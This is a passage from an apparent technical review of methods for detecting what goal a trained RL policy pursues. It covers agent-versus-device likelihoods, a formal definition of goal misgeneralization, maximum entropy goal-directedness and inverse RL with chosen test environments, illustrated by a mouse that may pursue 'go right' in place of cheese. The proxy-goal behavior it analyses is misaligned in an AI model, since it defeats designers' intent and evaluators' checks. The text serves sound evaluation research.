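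However, those episodes came from only 15 pedestrians, each with fixed preferences. When Doering and colleagues averaged the results for each pedestrian and tested those averages, the fall was still 0.012, but the p-value rose to 0.052, making the once overwhelming evidence borderline. Among 15 pedestrians who were not in the network's training data, the effect was larger and remained significant after the same averaging (p = 0.0006), so Doering and colleagues rest their claim about the belief edits mainly on that group.

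### Agents and devices

The corridor example simply assumed the figure of 0.9. A goal determines which action is best, but not how often a policy that pursues it will slip. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the error rate as unknown. Their model agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over every value of ε from 0 to 1. If there are two actions to choose from, and the policy picks the better one in k out of n choices, the averaged likelihood is

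1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. For 17 out of 20 this is 1 / (21 × 1,140), or 1 in 23,940. Coin flips would produce the same record with probability 1 in 1,048,576, so the goal "go right" predicts it about 44 times better than chance does.

But "get the cheese" gets the same score, because C(20, 3) equals C(20, 17). The average includes error rates above one half, at which the policy mostly does the opposite of what its goal requires. An evaluator has to exclude those rates to tell the two goals apart. Excluding them assumes that the agent is roughly competent, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be established from behavior alone.

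Orseau and colleagues asked instead whether a system is better described as having a goal at all. They contrast two kinds of description, in the spirit of Dennett's stances. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description states what the system optimizes and derives its actions from that. Even a purely reactive system can be easier to describe as an agent. Their example is the network that picked moves in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Its device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short.

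To compare the descriptions, Orseau and colleagues take a weighted average of the likelihoods under all the agents they consider (M_g), and another under all the devices (M_d). They give each class a prior probability of one half, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The weights within each class also matter. In theory, a device could get the weight 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so that simpler devices count for more. But a program can contain a general-purpose planner, so any agent can be described as a device by adding a planner of fixed length. A prior that also penalizes long computation gives such programs less weight. However, it doesn't penalize the planning in agent descriptions, so almost everything starts to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving complicated goals a lower weight,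 but nothing in the behavior determines how much lower it should be.

The researchers tested the idea in a grid world with four colored balloons, and the only goals they considered were reaching each balloon. The devices could respond only to the kind of square in front of them and their own last move, which still allows about 280 trillion rule tables. They then steered an object along various paths and computed the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood. Lower numbers mean a better fit, and a gap of 1 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

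| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then turns to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, if agents may switch goals |
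| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

The roundabout path to the blue balloon shows that an agent need not be efficient. That balloon was hard to reach, so getting there at all was strong evidence of agency. The result also depends heavily on which agents are considered. When Orseau and colleagues required each agent to keep a single goal, the agent description's score for the path that changed direction worsened from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device description became the better fit.

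Two of the "device" verdicts are weaker than they seem. An observer might say that the wall-following object wants to avoid walls, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals, so the calculation never compared it with the wall-following rule. The random path is not really device-like. Its probability of 0.92 means only that the device description fit better than the other one. Picking among four moves at random for 100 steps gives a score of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than the score of either description.

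### A formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues used this distinction to define goal misgeneralization formally. A policy misgeneralizes if, in the test environment, its reward is low and its behavior is on average more probable under the mixture of agents than under the mixture of devices. The evaluator can then ask what the policy pursues, by weighting each reward function R by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the behavior τ:

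P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R).

They tested the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid world, with every accessible square as a possible goal. One script always took the shortest route to the square where the goal had been in training, even after the goal had moved. The definition gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as a script that went to the goal's new location. Another script imitated a policy that had memorized one route. It wandered at random until it crossed that route, and its probability of being an agent was 0.07. The definition therefore distinguishes a wrong goal from a general loss of skill, at least when the behavior is as clear-cut as in these scripts.

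This measure does not separate a proxy goal from a proxy cue. A mouse that wants to reach the corner and a mouse that uses the corner as a sign of cheese both run there skillfully and earn little reward. The measure also does not account for how much reward was available, so a mouse would count as misgeneralizing even if it was purposefully searching for a way to walled-off cheese. The evaluator has to rule out a proxy cue and unavailable reward with separate tests.

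Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over all possible goals, and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They did not apply the calculation to their CoinRun or maze policies.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A simpler approach leaves out the devices and compares each goal's predictions with random choice. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance a candidate goal predicts a policy's actions. They write the goal as a utility function U, which plays the same role here as a reward function.

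In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see which side it is on. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The candidate goal is to get the cheese, with a utility of +1 for success and −1 for failure.

#### From a goal to a prediction

To score a candidate goal, MacDermott and colleagues need to know what behavior it predicts. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. Considering every level of utility allows for imperfect agents, since a clumsy mouse can still pursue cheese. They measure randomness by entropy, the average of −ln π(a | s) over the actions the policy takes. Choosing the policy with the highest entropy avoids assumptions that the goal doesn't justify, such as a habit of erring to the left.

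For a single choice, these maximum entropy policies all have the same form:

π_β(a | s) = exp(β × E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | a′, s]),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. A negative β describes a policy that tends to pick the worst action.

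The mouse goes toward the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

#### From a prediction to a score

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting policy gives to the actions actually taken, minus the same quantity for random choice:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/n_t) ) ],

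where n_t is the number of actions available at step t. The best fit for the mouse is the policy that also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice between two directions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

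MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. With 20 independent choices, the 80% mouse would provide 20 × 0.193 = 3.9 units of evidence, or a likelihood ratio of about 47. This is far smaller than the ratio of 23 trillion because random choice predicts the mouse's moves much better than a goal that predicts the wrong move nine times out of ten.

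The maximum score rises with the number of choices and the number of actions available at each, so scores from different environments are not directly comparable. If the policy's actions cannot affect the utility, the score is 0. Doubling the utility, so that success is worth 2 points instead of 1, halves the best-fitting β and leaves the score unchanged. If β were fixed, a mouse that always goes to the cheese would appear more goal-directed when the cheese is worth 2 points than when it is worth 1.

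A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a policy with β = −∞ predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this for simplicity but note that one could make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance. An evaluator who wants to know what a policy pursues should use this signed score.

#### The algorithm

When an episode has many steps, the value of an action depends on what the policy will do later. MacDermott and colleagues handle this by working backward from the end. The value of action a in state s at step t is

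Q_t(s, a) = E[ U_t + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)) ],

where s′ is the next state and the sum runs over the next actions a′. The logarithm of the sum acts as a softened maximum, which for large β is close to the value of the best next action. For a known utility function, the algorithm is:

1. Start with some value of β.
2. Compute the values Q from the last step back to the beginning.
3. Turn them into a policy by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × Q).
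4. Compare the average utility that the real policy earns with the average that this model policy earns. Raise β if the real policy earns more, and lower it if it earns less.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the two averages match, then compute the score.

The fit has only one peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck at a lower peak. The mouse's real policy earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The model policy earns 0 at β = 0, so the search raises β to ln 2, where the model policy also earns 0.6.

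An evaluator with only recorded episodes can replace the expectation with an average over them. The warning about repeated levels also applies here. Short records inflate the score slightly, because the algorithm picks whichever β fits them best. A mouse that flips coins and happens to go toward the cheese 12 times out of 20 gets a score of 0.02, although its true score is 0.

### The corridor policy under two goals

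The goal "right" gives a utility of +1 for reaching the right-hand end and −1 otherwise. It perfectly predicts the mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, so its MEG score is always 0.69.

The score for "cheese" depends on where the evaluator puts the cheese. If the cheese is always on the right, "cheese" also predicts the mouse perfectly and scores 0.69. If it is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse goes toward it half the time. A model policy that goes toward the cheese with probability p then has an average log probability of 0.5 × ln p + 0.5 × ln(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals that of random choice, so "cheese" scores 0. The same calculation works for any other share of trials with the cheese on the right.

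| Share of tests with the cheese on the right | Score for "cheese" | Score for "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69, with negative β | 0.69 |

The policy is the same in every row. With the cheese on the right in 99% of the tests, the two scores are so close that an evaluator might dismiss the difference, even though the mouse went away from the cheese whenever it was on the left. The evaluator should therefore score the distinguishing environments separately from the rest. The bottom row, where all the cheese is on the left, shows why the sign of β matters. "Cheese" and "right" get the same unsigned score there, even though the mouse never went to the cheese.

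A mouse that chose "right" out of thoughtless habit would score just as high, because with only one choice to make, choosing "right" and reaching the right-hand end are the same thing. The high score therefore does not show that the mouse has a goal in any richer sense. MEG compares a goal's predictions with chance, whereas the devices in Orseau and colleagues' comparison include mechanical rules. A barrier that forced the mouse to take a detour to the right-hand end would distinguish the goal from the habit.

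### Results in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid world. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares in between, while wind sometimes pushes it upward toward the cliff. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal square, loses 10 for entering a cliff square, and loses 1 for entering any other square.

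Each policy received two scores. The known-utility score uses the environment's own reward. The unknown-utility score uses a small neural network to search for the utility function over the squares that best predicts the policy.

One experiment made the goal easier by extending it from one square to as many as four, and scored an optimal policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal region | Known-utility score | Unknown-utility score |
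|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-utility score fell by about half, though not at every step. A policy's success at a task is weaker evidence that it is pursuing that task when many policies would do well at it. The unknown-utility score stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal region. A narrower goal, made up of only those squares, predicted the policy's movements better than the reward that had produced the policy.

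The policy was optimal for the wide goal, but a narrower goal scored higher, so the highest score doesn't reliably identify the intended goal. To find out whether the policy's goal includes the other squares, an evaluator would have to block the near ones and see whether the policy goes to the rest.

The other experiment added random moves to a good policy. With 10% of its moves random, the known-utility score was only 2.4, while the unknown-utility score was 26.1. With 50% random, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9. Both scores fall toward zero, as they should, but the known-utility score is far lower at both levels. A likely reason is that the maximum entropy model assigns much lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, whereas random moves are as common near a cliff as anywhere else. The true goal can therefore score badly because the model of mistakes is wrong, and a search over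 goals will then find a false one that fits the mistakes better.

The search is also imperfect. For a single goal square, it found a score of 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a search that uses a neural network may miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.

### Means that look like ends

A policy that pursues cheese must also control its own position, because it gets cheese by being where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in some situations the means will always score at least as well as the end. They define MEG toward a set of variables as the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. Suppose that once the values of some variables S are known, the policy's actions carry no further information about the outcome T. Then

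MEG toward T ≤ MEG toward S.

The proof takes any utility function for T and builds one for S that gives each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so both predict the same behavior. MacDermott and colleagues call S a pseudo-terminal goal because it is a means that looks just like something the policy values for its own sake. A policy that steers toward some outcome next week must also appear to steer toward the states tomorrow that lead to it, so an evaluator can find signs of long-term goals without waiting for the long term.

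The theorem also explains why a fixed cheese position is uninformative. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse's final position determines whether it gets the cheese. "Position" must then score at least as well as "cheese", even for a mouse that cares only about cheese. If the evaluator places the cheese at random, the final position no longer determines whether the mouse gets it, so the theorem does not apply to position alone. A mouse that always goes to the cheese then scores 0.69 for "cheese" but 0 for every utility function of position, because it ends up on each side equally often.

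### What a score depends on

The choice of variables affects MEG even more than the choice of goal. If the evaluator allows a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out of the variables and scoring only outcomes. But an evaluator who leaves out too much can miss a real goal. If nobody records the lamp's position, no utility function can show that the mouse was following it. A low score therefore means that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal, but the policy may still have one.

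Scores also depend on which states the policy visits. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if they take different actions in the starting state, because they may then spend the whole episode in different parts of the environment. They suggest that scoring a policy under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work. Scoring the corridor policy with the cheese in different places is a small version of this. Kenton and colleagues' causal test also uses interventions, but it gives only a yes-or-no answer.

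The other stated limit is the amount of computation required. The algorithm has to run different policies in the environment, so recordings are not enough unless the evaluator also has a simulator. Computing exact values for every state works in a grid of 40 squares, but not in a game where the network's input is pixels. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only in small worlds.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a measure intended to take less computation. It is the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell which method produced a policy. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a reward function, and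 both methods were equally common in its training data, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

They tested this on 10,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions each. The classifier's most useful feature was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies made for a reward did this less often. The classifier may help to tell whether a policy pursues any goal at all. It can't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, because it doesn't test for any particular goal, and it would classify good policies for both "get the cheese" and "go right" as made for a reward.

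### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on the goals, variables and environments considered. In their view, a score like MEG measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of that system.

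Part of their case consists of awkward examples. In a grid with no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random is as good as an optimal search. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the mouse will seem to pursue black holes perfectly. MEG gives a score of 0 in such cases, provided the evaluator models the outcome as the same for every action. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviors count as equally goal-directed. This seems harmless if the score measures evidence, since the mouse's behavior provides no evidence of a goal when its actions don't affect the outcome.

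Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Adding one more condition to a goal always produces a slightly different goal, and there is no general rule for deciding which version the mouse has. Rajcic and Søgaard add that Dennett's account, which underlies measures like MEG, allows several interpretations to be equally valid if each predicts well. They argue that a researcher who accepts that account and then claims to have measured the system's real goal has tacitly assumed an inner essence.

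Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that examining the network's internals helps. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal. They acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job. Raw weights are also an especially difficult input, so the result is weak evidence about methods that study a network's activity while it runs.

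One reply is that an evaluator can use a score that depends on how the system is described, because everyone who specifies the same goal, variables and range of environments will get the same MEG value. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may have practical value, as long as researchers state the modeling assumptions prominently and use the measures only where they are appropriate.

The reply answers the objection about granularity well. "This piece of cheese" and "any cheese" predict the same behavior until someone swaps the piece for another. If the evaluator cares about the difference, they can make the swap and score both goals on what the mouse does next. If the two goals predict the same behavior in every environment of interest, the evaluator can predict equally well with either.

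The reply is weaker when the evaluator wants to predict behavior outside the range of environments they specified. Stating the assumptions makes the score reproducible, but it doesn't make the score informative about other environments. For example, anyone can verify that "cheese" scores 0.69 when the cheese is always on the right, but predictions based on that score would fail every time the cheese was on the left.

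In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and a mouse that seems to walk away from the cheese may be bluffing. The causal graph then contains a loop, which MEG does not allow, and game theory methods that handle such loops need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. The problem is easier if both mice have frozen policies, because the second mouse no longer adapts to the first, so the evaluator can treat it as part of the environment and compute a score as before. That score would describe how the first mouse behaves with that particular rival, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test with others.

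## Recovering a reward function from chosen environments, and how this differs from inverse reinforcement learning

The scores described so far apply to goals that somebody has already proposed. An evaluator could instead use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which tries to infer a reward function from behavior and might find a goal that nobody had listed. Standard IRL uses data from one environment. These data narrow the reward function down to a set that often contains both the intended goal and its proxies. The set can shrink a great deal if the learner chooses the environments, but only if the agent acts competently in all of them.

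### What one environment reveals

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the basic condition in 2000, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on it. Number the states from 1 to d, and let R be a list of d rewards, one for each state. For a policy π, the matrix P_π gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and P_a does the same for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The policy π is optimal for R exactly when

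(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is a list of values: the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows π. In words, the policy's own action must lead, in every state, to places that are worth at least as much on average as the places any other action leads to.

For example, a mouse might always step right in a corridor of three squares, where a step right from the right-hand square leaves it in place. With γ = 0.9, the condition then reduces to two requirements. The reward on the right-hand square must be at least the reward on the middle square, and the reward on the left-hand square must be at most 0.1 times the middle reward plus 0.9 times the right-hand reward.

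Rewards of 0, 0 and 1, from left to right, meet both requirements. So do rewards of 0.85, 0 and 1, which describe a mouse that likes the left-hand end almost as much as the right. Its fondness for the left-hand end never shows in this corridor, because walking to the right-hand end is always slightly better than staying. But if an evaluator walled off the right-hand square, this mouse would go left and stay there, while a mouse that cared only about the right-hand end would have no reason to.

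### Rewards that behavior cannot separate

Some changes to the reward don't affect behavior in any environment, such as multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each. If every square gives the same reward, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward fits whatever the mouse does.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Along any path, the additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot affect. The table shows this shaping applied to a reward of 1 for each step that the mouse begins on the right-hand square, with Φ equal to 0, 1 and 2 from left to right.

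| Mouse's square and move | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, steps right | 0 | 0.9 |
| Left, steps left into the wall | 0 | 0 |
| Middle, steps right | 0 | 0.8 |
| Middle, steps left | 0 | −1 |
| Right, steps right into the wall | 1 | 0.8 |
| Right, steps left | 1 | −0.1 |

"Always step right" is the best policy under both columns of rewards. The plain rewards describe a mouse that wants to be at the right-hand end, while the shaped ones seem to describe one that enjoys stepping right.

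The difference matters when the recovered reward is used to make predictions. Suppose an evaluator uses each column, as rewards for choosing a direction, to predict what the mouse will do on ice that always carries it the opposite way. Under the plain rewards, the mouse should choose left and slide to the right-hand end. Under the shaped rewards, it should keep choosing right and stay against the left-hand wall, collecting 0.9 at every step. The shaped rewards give the wrong prediction because they incorporate how the mouse moves on the ordinary floor.

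The condition also can't distinguish between goals that never conflicted. If the state includes the cheese's position and the cheese is always on the right, states with cheese on the left never occur. The condition doesn't limit the rewards of those states, so "get the cheese" and "go right" both remain in the set.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behavior. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, considers an agent that chooses better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Kang states that two reward functions produce the same behavior from this agent in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, so no amount of data from that environment can distinguish them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result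 to much larger state spaces and adds that rewards can also vary freely on transitions that never happen.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) adds that the size of the rewards cannot be separated from the randomness of the choices. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time may want it a lot and choose carelessly, or want it a little and choose carefully. The paper also identifies an especially simple member of the set, log π(a | s), which rewards the agent for doing whatever it already tends to do. This closely resembles the degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

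An IRL algorithm has to pick from this set, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes different algorithms as representing different principles for picking. Ng and Russell's rule favors rewards that make the observed action better than the next-best action by a wide margin, and it penalizes large rewards. Economists who study sequences of choices often fix the reward of one action in each state. For example, a classic study of when to replace bus engines assumed the payoff of replacing an engine instead of estimating it. Neither approach helps with the mouse, because the observed action has the same margin under "get the cheese" and "go right" in training, and nobody knows the value of any of the mouse's actions in advance.

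### An experimenter who can build anything

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability covers constant rewards and changes of scale, which no experiment can resolve. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the experiments so far do not distinguish between two reward functions, and a new environment can reduce it.

They call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if both make the same policies optimal in every possible environment. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that this happens exactly when one function is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. Every reward function that isn't constant therefore has a standard form, in which the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for instance, become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Restricting rewards to states rules out potential shaping, which attaches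 rewards to moves. If the evaluator allowed such rewards, shaping would add an ambiguity that no experiment could remove.

Their definition of success does not require the learner to recover the true reward when that reward is constant. An agent with a constant reward has no preferences, so it may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that has them. A method that always recognized indifference would therefore misjudge some agents that do have preferences.

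A small grid illustrates experimental unidentifiability. Wherever the agent starts, it takes a shortest path to a square x. x may be the only rewarding square, but the agent would behave the same way in this grid if a second square, y, gave a smaller reward and the agent passed through it whenever a shortest path to x allowed. Amin and Singh then move the walls, and the agent's new route shows that y is rewarding too. In a third layout, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y.

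The third layout also gives a numerical bound on the preference. If the agent stays wherever it arrives and discounts reward by a factor of 0.8 per step, choosing y at 4 steps over x at 11 means that y is worth at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) as much as x. Changing the distances would tighten the estimate.

Amin and Singh turn this idea into an algorithm for an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. The algorithm needs only two actions and has two stages.

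1. Find the best and the worst state. The experimenter pairs up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to its partner. Staying in s reveals that s is worth at least as much as its partner, and leaving reveals the opposite. One environment can hold every pair at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst.
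2. Place every other state on a scale between those two. In state s, one action keeps the agent there. The other is a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent stays, s is worth at least as much as the gamble. The experimenter then adjusts α for each state separately and repeats, halving the range of possible values each time.

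For 100 states, finding the best one takes 7 experiments, because six halvings of 100 still leave two candidates. Finding the worst takes another 7. Pinning down the remaining rewards to within 0.01 of the full range takes 7 more, since 1/2⁷ is about 0.008. The total is 21. A million states would need only 20 + 20 + 7 = 47, because the number of experiments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where ε is the accuracy. (The searches for the best and worst states could even share experiments, since the winners and losers of the first round don't overlap. That would cut the 21 to 14.)

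These counts are slightly misleading because each experiment reveals the agent's whole policy, which is what it would do in every state. An evaluator who has to learn this by starting the agent in each of 100 states would need about 2,100 runs, which is still practical in a simulator. The more serious obstacle is that nobody can build a real maze in which one step takes the agent at random to one of two distant rooms.

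### An experimenter who can only move walls

Amin and Singh's second method works with whatever environments are available. After each experiment, the learner keeps the set of reward functions that fit all the behavior so far. For each available environment, it calculates how much of that set the least informative behavior the agent might show would rule out, and it picks the environment where this amount is largest. They prove that this greedy method does nearly as well as the best possible strategy does with n experiments, if the greedy method can use a logarithmic factor more experiments.

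They tested it in 10-by-10 mazes where the learner could only place walls. One random square gave a reward of 10, five others gave 1, and the rest gave 0. In each round, the learner compared 10 randomly drawn mazes and chose one. The error in the table is the largest mistake on any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

| How the learner chose mazes | Rounds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One maze, with the best layout and settings found | 1 | above 5 |
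| Best method that ignored earlier results | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy method | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy method | 25 | 0.27 |

An error above 5 is more than half the value of the main prize. An error of 0.97 is about the value of a minor square, so that estimate could still miss a minor goal entirely. An evaluator is likely to overlook a weak second goal in a policy that mostly does what its designers intended. Only the greedy method got well below 0.97, and it was still improving after 25 rounds, while the others had leveled off.

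### Choosing the environment where the candidates disagree most

The greedy method tries to rule out as many reward functions as possible, including ones that differ only in ways that would never affect behavior. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, focus instead on differences that would matter. They start from a probability distribution over reward functions, based on the demonstrations so far. For each environment T, they ask how much reward the best compromise policy would lose, on average, compared with policies tailored to each candidate reward. They then pick the environment where this loss is largest:

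max over T of min over π of E_R[ V*(R, T) − V(π; R, T) ],

where V* is the highest value any policy can achieve under reward R, and V is the value that π achieves.

Suppose an evaluator thinks "get the cheese" and "go right" are equally likely, and reaching either goal is worth 1. With the cheese on the right, one policy satisfies both goals and the loss is 0. With the cheese on the left of an open corridor, any policy fails at one of them, so the average loss is 0.5. With the cheese on the left behind a solid wall, going right is the best policy under either goal, and the loss is 0 again. The rule therefore picks the open corridor with the cheese on the left, as a careful person would to tell the two goals apart.

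The regret search that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used also finds such environments, but it measures loss under the known intended reward. Here the reward is unknown, so the learner searches for environments where the remaining candidate rewards disagree. If the largest loss falls to zero, the average of the candidate rewards yields an optimal policy in every available environment, and the learner can stop even if the reward is still ambiguous.

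In their first test, the learner added obstacles to a maze with three goal squares and patches of lava, and watched the expert run each layout twice. After three layouts, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that watched the expert in a single fixed maze found only the nearest goal, since the expert had no reason to visit the others. Randomly placed obstacles did not reveal all the goals either.

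The second test used simulated robots and a continuous maze. Each reward-learning method received 50 demonstrations in total. The researchers then used each recovered reward to train new policies in environments where they had not observed the expert. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Reward from chosen environments | Reward from random environments | Reward from one environment | Direct copying of the expert |
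|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Seeing the expert in several environments clearly helped with the robots. Choosing those environments deliberately made a large difference in the maze, but not in Hopper or HalfCheetah, where random choice scored slightly higher and the gaps were within the margin of error. The robots' environments differed in gravity and body shape, and such changes may not bring many rival rewards into conflict. (Copying won in Swimmer because the same movements worked in all the variants.)

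### Results from 2026

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of a run's features, so behavior in an environment gives evidence only about differences in reward between the runs that are possible there.

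In the mouse's training corridor, a run to the right ends with both the cheese and the right-hand end, and any other run ends with neither. Behavior there can show that the two weights have a positive sum, but not how the sum divides between them. If the cheese is on the left, one run ends with the cheese and another with the right-hand end, so the mouse's choice shows which weight is larger. To learn how much larger, the evaluator would have to vary the distances, as in Amin and Singh's grid.

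Larian and colleagues also built an algorithm that first selects environments with complementary tests and then selects feedback within them. Across 50 grid worlds with different layouts, the learned reward led to optimal behavior in every layout they had held back. The choice of environments mattered more than their number, since feedback chosen at random did worse with the same budget even though it drew on slightly more environments (an average of 5.2 instead of 4.3 when the feedback consisted of demonstrations).

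Their algorithm is for a teacher who already knows the true reward and wants to convey it, so an evaluator who doesn't know the reward cannot use it. Their comparison of feedback types is more useful here. With unlimited data, a person who can say which of any two runs is better reveals more about the reward than one who only demonstrates the task. A policy without language cannot say which run is better, but an evaluator can often turn the question into a choice by building an environment where both runs start from the same place, as with Amin and Singh's pairs of states.

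Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many demonstrations a learner needs if it can choose from a fixed collection of environments. Their method cycles through all the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment where the expert's behavior would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. They prove that the loss from using the recovered reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments.

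In a set of 100 mazes, a version that skipped the initial rounds did as well after 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes one by one did after 100. When all the environments revealed the same information, choosing among them carefully gave no advantage.

Their guarantee for environments outside the collection includes an error that no amount of data removes, because some parts of the reward cannot be learned from any of the available environments. If a lamp sits next to the cheese in every available maze, the learner cannot find out whether the mouse values the lamp, and its prediction for a maze that separates the lamp from the cheese may be badly wrong.

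The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed unsolvable mazes as uninformative. The expert in these experiments sometimes takes inferior actions, but does so less often when they would lose it more reward. In a maze with no reachable goal, it moved at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally valuable. An evaluator would find random movement harder to interpret, because a trained policy may also move at random when it can't find its way.

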